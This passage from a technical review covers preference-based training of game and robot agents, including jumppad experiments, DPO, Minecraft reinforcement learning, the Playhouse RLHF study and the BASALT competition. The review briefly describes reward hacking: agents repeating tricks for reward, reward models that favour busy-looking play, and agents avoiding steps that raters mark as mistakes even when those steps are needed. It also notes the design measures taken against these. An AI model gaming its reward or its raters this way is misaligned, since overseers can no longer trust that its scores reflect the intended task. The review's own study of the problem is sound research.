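The starting policy also mattered. Jelley and colleagues repeated the procedure with the agent they had trained from scratch on 300 recordings. That agent had gone left in fewer than 10% of runs. Even with a reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, it learned to go left much less well than the agent first trained on the year of mixed play. They warn that these results vary a lot between training runs, but the difference is in the direction the mode-weight formula suggests.

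### Cloning the best runs first

A day of play per agent is long for such a simple task, so Jelley and colleagues added a stage they call preference fine-tuning to shorten it. They used the reward model to score the runs it had been trained on, kept the top 20%, and fine-tuned the agent on them by behavioural cloning. This took less than an hour on four graphics processors and required no new play. As in the reinforcement learning stage, they trained only the small network after the transformer.

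Preference fine-tuning reweights the mixture more crudely than the formula with exp(r/β). The formula raises or lowers every run's weight smoothly, while preference fine-tuning gives the top 20% of runs equal weight and drops the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues describe such filtering as an approximation to a target distribution that favours high rewards. In Bleeding Edge, about 30% of the fine-tuned agent's runs went left. If the reward model ranks the runs correctly, the top 20% will all be the quicker left-going runs, and an agent that cloned them perfectly would always go left.

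The real agent went left more often after this stage, but not every time. The stage still improved the later reinforcement learning with every reward model the researchers tried. The smallest reward model had probably trained on only about 15 runs, so its top 20% would be three runs, or roughly half a minute of play.

The reward model was not trained further in the meantime, so the benefit must come from using its scores sooner. REINFORCE learns little from a run to the wrong jumppad, and at first about 70% of the agent's runs end at the wrong jumppad or at none. After preference fine-tuning, more of the live runs, which are slow to collect, show the behaviour the researchers want to reinforce. Jelley and colleagues compare this stage to a single round of Reinforced Self-Training, a language-model method that repeats a cycle of generating, filtering and cloning, and they suggest that more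 rounds might help here too.

After preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the final agent reached the left jumppad in nearly 100% of runs. The researchers could also train an agent to use the right jumppad, but this was harder, and the next section explains why. Reinforcement learning could remove most of the failures left after supervised fine-tuning because the agent trained on situations from its own play, and runs in which it drifted off course and missed the jumppad scored badly.

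### Direct preference optimisation

The steps so far require a reward model and a day of live play. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which language-model developers have used widely since 2023, avoids both. It starts from the same formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

r(τ) = β log(π*(τ) / π₀(τ)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. If both runs began in the same situation, β log Z is the same for both and cancels out. A developer can then replace the reward model's scores with probabilities from the policy itself and train on the preference pairs directly:

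L(π) = Σ −log σ(β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)])

The expression β log(π/π₀) acts as a hidden reward, so Lambert describes DPO as learning a reward model and a policy at once. Training increases the hidden reward of the preferred run relative to that of the other run. As with an ordinary reward model, training gives the most weight to pairs that the hidden reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

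The probability of a run depends on both the agent's actions and the game's responses. The responses have the same probability under the old and new policies, so they cancel too, and log(π/π₀) becomes a sum over the agent's actions. Small changes add up over a run, so raising the probability of each of 100 actions by 5% makes the whole sequence about 130 times as likely.

DPO could not use the Bleeding Edge comparisons as they are, because Jelley and colleagues compared runs across all four starting points, and Z can differ between starting points. They would have to compare only runs from the same starting point or correct for the difference in Z. They call DPO a promising next step but did not test it.

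DPO's simple loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two runs, so, as Lambert notes, training can lower both as long as the rejected run's probability falls further. For example, the loss would improve if the preferred run became half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The lost probability would go to other runs, which in a game could include running into a wall, and the preference pairs contain no information about whether those runs are any good.

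Basic DPO is also limited because it learns from a fixed set of runs. The Bleeding Edge reward model could score 9,600 new runs as the agent changed, including runs with new mistakes. An agent trained with basic DPO gets no feedback on mistakes it starts making during training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several language-model comparisons, though he considers the starting model and the data much more important than the choice of method.

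### DPO on robots, vehicles and Minecraft agents

Robots face much the same problem as game agents, since they also choose long sequences of actions from images. In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) studied a task similar to picking a jumppad. They tried to get a robot that could already fold clothes to fold them the way one person preferred. For each preference, they used 60 demonstrations of the preferred style and 60 of an unwanted one. They compared DPO and related methods with a policy trained only on the preferred demonstrations.

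The preference methods worked better and needed fewer demonstrations. RKO, a new method, worked best. It labels each demonstration as good or bad and gives more weight to cases where wanted and unwanted folding look alike. The unwanted demonstrations seem to have helped by showing the robot what to stop doing. Training still involved some new play, because a person collected some of the demonstrations by taking over while the robot was working.

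The comparison in *VL-DPO* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, is less favourable to DPO. The study used a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to choose between possible paths for a car. DPO alone, trained on these choices, scored 7.44 on a measure of human preference, imitating the path that people had rated highest scored 7.84, and doing both scored 8.16. The paper concludes that DPO works best as an addition to imitation. This fits the Bleeding Edge result, where imitating the best runs also helped, although the next stage there was reinforcement learning.

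DPO can also make successful behaviour more efficient. In *NORA-1.5* (2025), a real robot needed an average of 7.0 short sequences of movements to grasp an object after DPO, compared with 9.7 before. The preferences came from automatic rewards. In simulation, the improvements ranged from marginal to substantial.

In a long run, it is hard to tell which actions a preference refers to. *RoDiF* (2026) applies DPO to whole trajectories by assuming that each step of the preferred run is likely to be better than the matching step of the other. This assumption is often doubtful in a game, where a player can start badly and recover. Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* that, for language-model agents, comparing whole trajectories gives a stable signal but makes it unclear which actions deserve credit, while comparing single steps is more precise but noisier. They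 got the best results when they also compared groups of related actions.

Comparing single steps is also difficult in practice. A language model can write two replies to the same prompt, but a robot that has knocked something over cannot easily go back and try the other action. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies such irreversible interactions as one obstacle to using language-model methods on robots. A game may have the same problem unless the studio can save and reload the exact situation.

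*WMPO* (2025) compared several robot-training methods, giving each the same number of real runs. As that number grew, DPO stopped improving, which the paper attributes to its reuse of a fixed dataset. The paper's own method, WMPO, trains inside a learned simulation and kept improving. However, the online method, which updated the policy directly from real runs, often did poorly when it could make only a few updates, so a small amount of new play is not always better than a fixed dataset.

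The closest test to the game experiments is in Minecraft. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) worked with STEVE-1 and GROOT, another agent that follows goals. They had an agent attempt a task about a hundred times and paired its best runs with its worst, judged mostly by the game's own rewards. They then used the DPO loss to train only the goal vector that the policy takes as input, keeping the policy itself frozen. Repeating the process with new runs kept improving performance for up to three rounds.

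Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72% for GROOT and 82% for STEVE-1. These averages are much higher because of tasks where the agents had been very weak. On one such task, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a 517% improvement. GROOT's median improvement across all 17 tasks was 34%.

Zhao and colleagues also compared DPO with cloning only the good runs, and cloning did poorly. On one task, GROOT succeeded in 42% of attempts before training, 57% after DPO on the goal and 18% after cloning. They argue that cloning cannot discourage common but unsuccessful behaviour. That could explain why the agent failed to improve, but a perfect clone of successful runs should not do worse than before. The drop suggests that the agent learned something misleading from a small set of runs. Cloning the best runs did help in Bleeding Edge, so its value probably depends on the task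 and on how much the selected runs have in common.

When the researchers trained the entire policy with DPO, it often did well in the conditions it had trained in. But in changed surroundings, adjusting only the goal worked 13.4% better. This indirectly supports Jelley and colleagues' decision to freeze most of their agent, since it suggests that freezing protects what an agent already knows.

STEVE-1 never succeeded on two of the 17 tasks, either before or after training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least an occasional success to learn from.

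## When the wanted behaviour is rare or gets forgotten

Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, a rare mode can become common. Suppose a route that scores 1 makes up 0.5% of an agent's runs, and every other run scores 0.4. With β at 0.1, the route's share under the best policy is 67%. But the agent has to take the route during training before training can reinforce it. If the agent plays 16 runs between updates, as in Bleeding Edge, only about 8% of batches will include the route.

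In the other 92% of batches, REINFORCE makes the route slightly rarer, because it reinforces only other runs. The batches with the route outweigh this on average, but progress is very slow at first. In a simplified agent that chooses once between two results, raising the probability of the better one from 0.5% to 50% takes about 58 times as much training as raising it from 30% to 50%.

Coverage means that the starting policy produces the wanted behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. This depends on both how common the behaviour is and how much training there is. A route taken 0.5% of the time would appear about 48 times in the 9,600 runs of the Bleeding Edge experiment, but about 7,000 times in the 1.4 million games that Baker and colleagues used in Minecraft. Coverage also depends on where the agent starts, because a behaviour that is common overall can be almost absent from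 some starting points.

### The right-hand jumppad

After a day of reinforcement learning without preference fine-tuning (cloning the highest-scoring runs first), the agent was reaching the right jumppad in only about 40% of runs. Jelley and colleagues had expected this jumppad to be no harder to teach than the left one.

They found a likely cause in the fine-tuned agent's earlier runs. The runs that reached the left jumppad had begun fairly evenly at all four starting points. Half of all runs begin at the right-hand starting points, but only 1% of the runs that reached the right jumppad had begun there. If about 30% of all runs reached the right jumppad, the agent reached it in about 59% of runs from the left-hand points and 0.6% of runs from the right-hand ones. At that rate, a batch of 16 runs has about a 5% chance of including any that reached the right jumppad from the right-hand points,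 and a whole day of training would include about 29.

A success rate of 40% is consistent with an agent that learned the route from one side only. Such an agent could succeed in at most half its runs, and it would score 40% if it succeeded in 80% of runs from the left-hand points and none from the right-hand ones. But the researchers' training curves show only the overall rate, and an agent that had learned the route moderately well from every starting point could also score 40%. Counting successes separately for each starting point would show which of the two had happened.

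The reward model had the same shortage of examples. Its 1,000 training runs would have included only about three that started on the right-hand side and reached the right jumppad, and the smallest set of about 15 runs probably included none. The reward model may therefore have scored such runs badly when they occurred, which would have slowed training further.

To test their explanation, Jelley and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base agent, which reached the jumppads by a wider variety of routes. It learned to go left and right more evenly than the fine-tuned agent had, although it still did slightly better on the left. But it started from a lower success rate, improved more slowly and finished lower. The reward models may partly explain this, because they were trained on the fine-tuned agent's runs and may have been less accurate on the base agent's more roundabout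 ones.

Results from the agent trained from scratch on 300 recordings are weaker evidence for the same explanation, because they varied a lot between training runs. This agent was worse than the fine-tuned agent at learning to go left but better at learning to go right. If the difference is real, a year of mixed play helped little with a route that the agent hardly ever tried from half its starting points.

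With an extra stage of preference fine-tuning and the reward model trained on 500,000 comparisons, the agent learned to go right almost every time within the same day of reinforcement learning. Jelley and colleagues attribute this to the agent producing more of the preferred behaviour before reinforcement learning began.

It is less obvious how the stage helped from the right-hand points, because the 200 runs the agent cloned could have included only about three that started there. The agent may have learned a general tendency to head for the right jumppad, which carried over to the other starting points. The selection also left out runs from the right-hand points to the wrong jumppads, whereas reinforcement learning alone kept giving those runs partial credit.

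### Learning a long task one step at a time

Baker and colleagues gave their Minecraft agent the much harder task of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes. A reward for the pickaxe alone would have been almost useless, because the agent would practically never have earned it.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each step once it has done the ones before. It will finish the whole task in one game out of ten billion. But if every step earns a reward, training can make the first step reliable, then the second, and so on, so that the agent reaches the next reward in about one game out of ten.

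The researchers wrote such a reward by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe and listing everything a player needs to make it. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth 1 point in total, each kind that required coal was worth 2, and each kind that required iron was worth 4. They divided the points for each kind by the number a player needs, so each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20 of a point. They did this to keep the agent from collecting planks instead of making a crafting table. Each diamond pickaxe was worth 8 points, with no limit on how many the agent could make.

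Even this detailed reward could mislead the agent. Once a player has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down. But this leaves behind the crafting table, which the player needs for the next pickaxe.

Training ran for about six days and covered 1.4 million games, equal to more than 26 years of play. The results depended heavily on the starting policy. A network with random parameters received almost no reward and never learned to gather logs reliably. Even when the agent is already facing a tree, chopping one log requires 60 attack actions in a row. If each action has a one-in-two chance of being an attack, the chance of 60 in a row is about one in a billion billion.

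The base agent did much better, earning about 13 points. It learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not the next step, smelting the ore into ingots. Baker and colleagues think that even when the agent had the materials, it was too unlikely to smelt iron for training to build on that behaviour. Its training videos had included players using furnaces, so a behaviour can be present in the data and still be too rare in the agent's play.

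The early-game agent, the version first fine-tuned on videos of players starting new worlds, did best, earning about 25 points. The table compares how often it and human players with the same goal obtained the most advanced items.

| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamonds | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent made iron pickaxes more often than people did and found diamonds about as often, but it was much worse at the final step, making a diamond pickaxe. About four in five of the people who found diamonds also made the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight for the agent. The agent may often have found fewer than the three diamonds a pickaxe takes. It also seldom had the chance to practise this step, since it had no diamonds in more than 80% of games.

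The early-game agent was a better starting point for training than the most capable agent. In preliminary experiments with somewhat different settings, Baker and colleagues compared it with that more capable agent, which they had fine-tuned on house-building recordings and which could already make stone tools. The house-building agent improved faster at first, but after 800,000 games the early-game agent overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. One possible reason is that people with ten minutes to build a simple house have little use for iron, so copying them may have made smelting even rarer. The final difference in reward was small, though, and each of the Minecraft results comes from a single training run.

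### Skills lost before they earn a reward

At the start of reinforcement learning, the early-game agent could obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Getting further depended on skills it might have learned from videos but had not yet had a chance to use. Ideally, it would keep those skills, because they lead to more reward. But the same network controls both chopping wood and smelting iron, so training it to do one can damage its ability to do the other, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

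To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, which they kept frozen:

penalty = ρ × KL(π₀, π)

The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty puts the starting policy first, reversing the order in the earlier formula for J. This order makes the penalty especially large when the new policy gives almost no probability to an action that the starting policy often takes.

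The penalty also replaced an entropy bonus, a common extra reward for acting more randomly. Random keypresses achieve very little in Minecraft, so when the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another, it is better off imitating people, whose actions tend to lead to new situations.

The agent could not learn to pursue the reward when ρ was too high, and it lost its skills when ρ was too low. The researchers therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, so it would have fallen to about 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds. This let the agent move further from human play once it had learned to use the skills it needed.

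Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 games. The agent got better at obtaining the four items it already could, but never learned to make anything else. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop logs and make planks.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed the learning rate as well as the penalty. Without a penalty, the agent did not learn to collect logs at the usual rate, so the researchers tried five rates and used the best, which was about a seventh of the usual one. The lower rate might explain why the agent progressed more slowly, but it does not easily explain why progress stopped. A more direct test would be to pause training at intervals, give the agent the materials for a wooden pickaxe and count how often it makes one.

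Forgetting was probably less of a danger in Bleeding Edge, where the agent learned without a penalty. A crossing takes only ten seconds and uses much the same skills every time, so no important skill goes unused for thousands of games. The researchers also left most of the network unchanged.

### Actions that cloning leaves out

Poor coverage can begin with the first round of cloning, before any narrowing. If people sometimes take an action that doesn't happen to appear in the recordings, the clone may never try it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, studied this problem in robots and proposed a way to reduce it. They measure coverage by comparing the clone, π, with the demonstrator, π_D, whose actions it copies:

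π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_D(a | s) for every situation s and action a

If γ is 0.1 and the demonstrator takes an action 20% of the time, the clone must take it at least 2% of the time. The clone may then need up to ten times as many tries to produce that action. If γ is zero, the clone might never produce it.

Their proof that cloning can fail uses a choice between three actions. The demonstrator picks A 96% of the time, and B and C 2% each. A earns nothing, and either B or C earns a reward, but nobody knows which. There is a 66% chance that ten demonstrations all show A. If they do, the clone always picks A, so further practice cannot reveal whether B or C earns the reward. Reinforcement learning that relies on the clone's own play will never do even as well as the demonstrator, who earns the reward 2% of the time.

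The proof treats the clone as a table of counts, which gives an unseen action a probability of exactly zero. A neural network normally gives it some small probability, so the action would be very rare rather than impossible. Wagenmaker and colleagues also cite language-model studies in which models with lower training loss sometimes did worse after fine-tuning because they had become overconfident.

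Making the clone act at random some of the time is a flawed remedy. Random actions do harm in situations where the clone already acts well, and, like other small errors, they add up over a long run. They are also very unlikely to be useful when there are many actions to choose from. The Bleeding Edge controls, for example, allow nearly 60 million combinations of buttons and joystick positions.

Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. They use Bayes' rule to average over all the policies that the demonstrator could have had, giving more weight to those that fit the recordings better. If every policy is equally plausible beforehand, the probability of an action is:

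(times the demonstrator took the action + 1) / (times the demonstrator was in the situation + number of possible actions)

The method is named after this posterior estimate. The table shows the result with three possible actions when every demonstration shows action A.

| Demonstrations of this situation | Ordinary clone's chance of A | Posterior estimate for A | Posterior estimate for B and for C |
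|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 20% each |
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 8% each |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 1% each |

The method then mixes a small share of this estimate into the ordinary clone. The mixture provably has the same guarantee on initial performance as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. The extra variety does little harm because the clone may be wrong anyway where demonstrations are scarce.

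For the demonstrator's rarer actions, γ is then about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of possible actions and H is the number of steps in a run. No method with the same performance guarantee can achieve a γ much larger than 1/A. With equal random noise everywhere, the guaranteed γ at this level of performance shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. These guarantees would be of little use in a game with 60 million possible actions, unless the agent can treat similar actions alike.

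Real robots move continuously and seldom see exactly the same situation twice, so the researchers replace the counts with a group of neural networks. They train each network on a different random sample of the demonstrations, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. If the networks predict different actions in a situation, the demonstrations probably don't determine what to do there. The researchers measure this disagreement and add a matching amount of random noise to the demonstrated actions while training the final policy. This stage needs no rewards and no new practice.

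### How much the extra variety helps

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a pan on the stove. They let each pretrained policy practise, and they trained a second network to predict which actions lead to success. In the final test, the policy proposed 32 actions at every step and the robot took the one the second network rated highest. This approach, called best-of-N sampling, can only choose among actions the policy proposes.

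| First stage of training | Success before practice | After 1,000 practice runs | After 2,000 practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior Behavioral Cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies started with about the same success rates, which gave little indication of how much each could improve. After 2,000 practice runs, equal noise was about 11 percentage points ahead of ordinary cloning, and the posterior method was about 27 points ahead. On another set of simulated tasks, the advantage over ordinary cloning was smaller, at 2 to 13 points after 2,000 runs. In one case, equal noise did slightly better than the posterior method after 1,000 runs.

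They also trained a real robot arm with ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice runs, the ordinary clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts, and the posterior version improved from 7 to 13. When the task was to pick up a banana, the ordinary clone went from 2 to 10 and the posterior version from 4 to 16. These are large differences, but 20 attempts give only a rough estimate of each success rate.

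A further experiment, in which the task was to lift an object, suggests why the method helps. The researchers used one of two policies to collect practice runs, and either the same policy or the other to propose actions in the final test.

| Policy that practised | Policy that proposed actions in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | Ordinary clone | 68.1% |
| Ordinary clone | Posterior | 82.7% |
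| Posterior | Ordinary clone | 29.4% |
| Posterior | Posterior | 81.3% |

The improvement came from having a wider choice of actions in the test, and practising with the posterior policy brought no advantage. This result may apply only to best-of-N sampling, where the policy's roles in practice and in the test are easy to separate. With methods that learn from the agent's own practice, which are closer to the one in Bleeding Edge, the posterior policy still reached 75% success on some tasks with about half as much practice as the ordinary clone.

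Wagenmaker and colleagues limited the number of demonstrations, often to between 5 and 30 per task, so that the robots would have room to improve. On one task, ordinary cloning caught up with their method once they provided 50. The method may therefore add little to a base agent trained on more than 70,000 game recordings, at least in situations that players often encounter. It seems better suited to the fine-tuning stage, because the Bleeding Edge fine-tuning set had only about 25 recordings for each combination of jumppad and starting point, if they were evenly spread.

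Even there, the method might not have recovered the missing route. Random variation in each joystick movement can turn a near miss into a success, but going to a different jumppad requires a consistent change of direction over several seconds. Small chances also multiply, so if a route depends on five unusual choices and the clone makes each one a tenth as often as people do, it will take the route one hundred-thousandth as often. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe coverage of the demonstrator's actions as necessary in some cases, but not enough to guarantee efficient learning.

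### More good runs, fewer routes

Narrowing an agent's behaviour before reinforcement learning still has clear advantages. In Bleeding Edge, fine-tuning made failed runs much rarer, so there were more useful runs to learn from, and a person comparing runs would spend less time watching failures. But it also nearly eliminated the route from the right-hand starting points to the right jumppad.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how much training the developer can do. Suppose one agent, like the fine-tuned one, goes right in 59% of runs from one side and 0.6% from the other, while an imagined second agent goes right in 10% of runs wherever it starts. In a batch of 16 runs split evenly between the two sides, the first agent averages nearly five successes and the second fewer than two. The first will probably be ahead after a short period of training, but it can't get far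 past 50% unless it learns the route from the other side. The second has no such limit.

A developer could avoid much of this problem by checking the runs from each starting point before reinforcement learning begins. Starting every run on the neglected side would only double the number of useful examples, so adding recordings of people taking the missing route from there would probably help more. In Bleeding Edge, the 1,000 runs the researchers had already collected for the reward model would have been enough to reveal the gap.

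## What human judgements have achieved in games

The Bleeding Edge experiment labelled its comparisons with a fixed rule, and the Minecraft experiment rewarded its agent for items on a hand-written list. Neither tested whether people's own judgements can steer a game agent. A few other studies used people, or recordings of people, and these studies differ a lot in scale and in what they asked people to judge.

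### Marking progress and mistakes in the Playhouse

The largest of these studies took place in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house where one player, the setter, asks another, the solver, to do something or answer a question. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how a DeepMind team trained an agent to be the solver.

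The team first trained an agent to imitate the behaviour in recordings of pairs of people, and it was often competent. People then acted as setters in five-minute games with the agent. In some games, a second person watched, took over the agent's controls when it was failing, and handed them back after completing the task.

Raters went through the recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. If the setter had asked for the orange duck to go on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck or entering the bedroom counted as progress. Picking up a different object or knocking things over counted as a mistake. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 games, or about 14 per game. At five minutes per game, that is more than 30,000 hours of play.

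The researchers chose marks because they found whole games too different to compare. One setter might want a tower and another might ask about the colour of a chair, and even two games with the same beginning soon diverge. A mark compares two moments in the same game instead. The reward model gives a score, U, to everything that has happened up to a given moment. If there are only positive marks between an earlier and a later moment, training uses the Bradley–Terry loss to push the later score above the earlier one:

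loss = −log σ(U(later) − U(earlier))

If there are only negative marks, the two scores swap places in the formula. Training skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them. Where there are no marks, a separate penalty discourages the score from changing.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U:

rₜ = U(t + 1) − U(t)

The rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, apart from a discount on later rewards. This makes it harder for the agent to gain reward by repeating a trick. If picking up the duck raises U by 1 and dropping it lowers U by 1, doing both fifty times gives no net reward. The team also tried a reward model that predicted the raters' marks directly and used them as rewards. The resulting agent was better than one trained by cloning alone, but significantly worse than one trained with the model based on U.

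A reward model could also learn to reward busy-looking play and ignore the instruction. To discourage this, the researchers altered about a third of the training examples, either by attaching an instruction from another game or by replacing what the solver had said. They treated the altered examples as mistakes.

Reinforcement learning with live setters would have been too slow, so the team recreated the start of a recorded game and replayed the setter's part while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter cannot answer clarifying questions, which limited what the agent could learn about conversation. The agent also continued behavioural cloning on human games throughout this stage, so it needed a KL penalty only on the decision of when to speak.

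In live games afterwards, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, which is about 93% of the success rate of human solvers. The agent trained by cloning alone did significantly worse. On an automatic test of putting one object next to another, the cloned agent had stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

Raters also judged recorded attempts at 162 scenarios, taken from games in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. The agent trained on human judgements did better than both the cloned agent and another cloned agent more than twice its size. It also finished tasks faster. Another agent, trained with programmed rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but badly on the 162 scenarios, so what it learned did not carry over to what people asked for.

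The team also tested whether repeating the process would help. They collected and marked 55,000 games in which setters asked for a tower, trained an agent, then did the same with 66,000 games played by the new agent. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it scored higher than people on a test of tower requests.

This is strong evidence that human judgements can improve a cloned agent, but the raters judged whether the solver was doing what the setter had asked. A rater would give similar marks to a solver who carried the duck to the shelf quickly and one who carried it slowly. The marks therefore selected for success, and the results give little information about choosing one style from several successful ones. Abramson and colleagues also warn that raters tend to judge what they can see at the moment. An agent might avoid a step that raters often mark as a mistake, even when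 that step is the only way to reach the goal.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward function

The MineRL BASALT competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 set four Minecraft tasks that depend more on taste and have no reward function. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes the tasks and the results. Agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall and position themselves for a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The time limits ranged from 3 minutes for the cave to 12 minutes for the house.

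Teams could start from OpenAI's pretrained Minecraft agent and more than 600 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks. The organisers supplied a baseline, the pretrained agent fine-tuned on these recordings by behavioural cloning. After the deadline, paid judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done the task better. The organisers turned 3,049 valid answers from 65 judges into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for players of competitive games, and normalised the scores for each task.

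Two of the entries, KAIROS and KABasalt, used people's preferences in training. KAIROS showed people pairs of videos of the agent, trained a reward model on their choices, and combined that reward with imitation of the recordings. KABasalt similarly planned to follow imitation with training on a learned reward.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
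| Second person | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First person | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winner | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

On average, both preference-based entries scored slightly below the cloning baseline. They did a little better on the house and clearly worse on the animal pen. These differences are small compared with the gap of about 2.5 points between the baseline and people.

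GoUp won by dividing each task between learned parts and scripts. Its team labelled about 26,000 images to train networks that recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Hard-coded action sequences built the house's pillars, walls and doors. People's knowledge helped a great deal, but they supplied it as labels and code instead of preferences. The second-placed team copied actions from the most similar moments in the recordings, and the third improved the cloning baseline.

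The competition's limits made preference learning hard to test. When the organisers retrained the finalists' entries, they allowed at most four days on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. A team that split the feedback evenly would have two and a half hours per task, enough to watch 15 pairs of five-minute waterfall attempts at normal speed, or six pairs of 12-minute house-building attempts. Short clips would allow many more comparisons, but a few seconds of someone placing blocks show little about whether the finished house will suit the village.

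The engineering was also unfinished. KABasalt mainly made OpenAI's agent work with existing software libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, and the team was still developing its method when the report came out. The leaderboard has no version of either entry without the preferences, so they may have made the agents better or worse. Both teams won research prizes for their approaches despite their scores. Preference learning did not quickly beat plain cloning on these tasks, but the result doesn't show how a finished system with a Playhouse-sized budget would perform.

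### Teaching a route with good and bad marks

A smaller experiment more closely resembles the choice between jumppads. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, trained an agent to cross a simulated area to a fixed goal by a particular route. One version required a diagonal path through the middle, and the other a path along the right-hand edge and then the bottom edge. There were hazards off the chosen route that the agent could not sense, so the researchers could measure misalignment as the share of steps in which the agent hit one.

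For each route, the researchers recorded up to 50 human demonstrations of the correct way to go. They added 50 poor demonstrations in which people circled the goal without reaching it. One person watched replays of the poor demonstrations and marked behaviour as good or bad. Because people take a moment to react, the software applied each mark to the preceding 0.6 seconds.

The marks add a term to the usual imitation loss. With the researchers' settings, a single bad mark on an action adds this cost:

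cost = log 10 × π(a | s)

The penalty is about 1.15 if the policy gives the marked action a probability of 50%, and 0.23 if it gives it 10%. A good mark adds the same kind of penalty to every other action. The imitation loss still pulls the policy towards the recorded behaviour, so the trained policy is a compromise between the recordings and the marks. Suppose half the recorded players turn the wrong way at a fork, and the evaluator marks every wrong turn once. An ideal clone would turn the wrong way 50% of the time, while the policy that minimises the combined loss does so about 27% of the time. Several marks in quick succession strengthen the feedback, and if they double it, the figure falls to about 17%.

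With the strongest imitation method Poole and Lee tried, the marks reduced misalignment by up to 92% on the diagonal route and up to 67% on the route along the edges. They also report a 98% reduction, but that was for a simulated swimmer with automatic feedback, so it is not evidence about human judgement.

The edge route was harder because the poor demonstrations rarely followed it. Marks can change the weight of recorded behaviour, but they can't add a missing route, which is the coverage problem again. Nearly all of the effect came from the bad marks, and leaving out the good ones made little difference on either route. The number of marked recordings mattered more. Marking half of the poor demonstrations worked almost as well as marking all of them, while marking a fifth was barely better than marking none.

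Poole and Lee argue that comparisons are a poor way to teach precise behaviour because the winner may still be bad. For example, a run that hits three hazards beats one that hits five. This is a fair objection to relying on comparisons between bad runs, though a wider range of runs would include good ones. Their experiment does not settle the matter, because the evaluator never compared two runs directly. They tested a preference method by adding up the marks on each stretch of play and treating the higher total as the winner.

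The result is direct evidence that one person's judgements can help an agent keep to one route. But the task was a simple simulation, the researchers had chosen the route beforehand, and the good demonstrations already showed it. Like the Playhouse raters, the evaluator marked moments within a run, whereas Jelley and colleagues propose choosing between whole runs.

### Preferring human play to agent play

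Recordings of people can also supply preferences without anyone making a judgement. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ALIGN-GAP, a method for agents that play well but unnaturally. The agent first learns to score highly through reinforcement learning. The researchers then use a limited set of human recordings to change how it plays.

On a slippery obstacle course, for example, a beginner avoids the pits, a speedrunner heads for the finish, and an achievement hunter collects stars and opens boxes. An agent trained on the game's score may not play like any of them.

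To train the reward model, they take one stretch of human play and one stretch of the agent's play and always label the human one as better, then apply the Bradley–Terry loss. These labels differ from a designer's preference for one human style. The score that minimises the loss can be worked out from Bayes' rule. Given two stretches, one from each source, the odds that the first is the human one depend on how much more likely people are to produce it than the agent is, relative to the same ratio for the second. The best score is therefore:

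R(τ) = log(p_human(τ) / p_agent(τ)) + constant

Putting this score into the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the agent as the starting policy and β at 1, gives:

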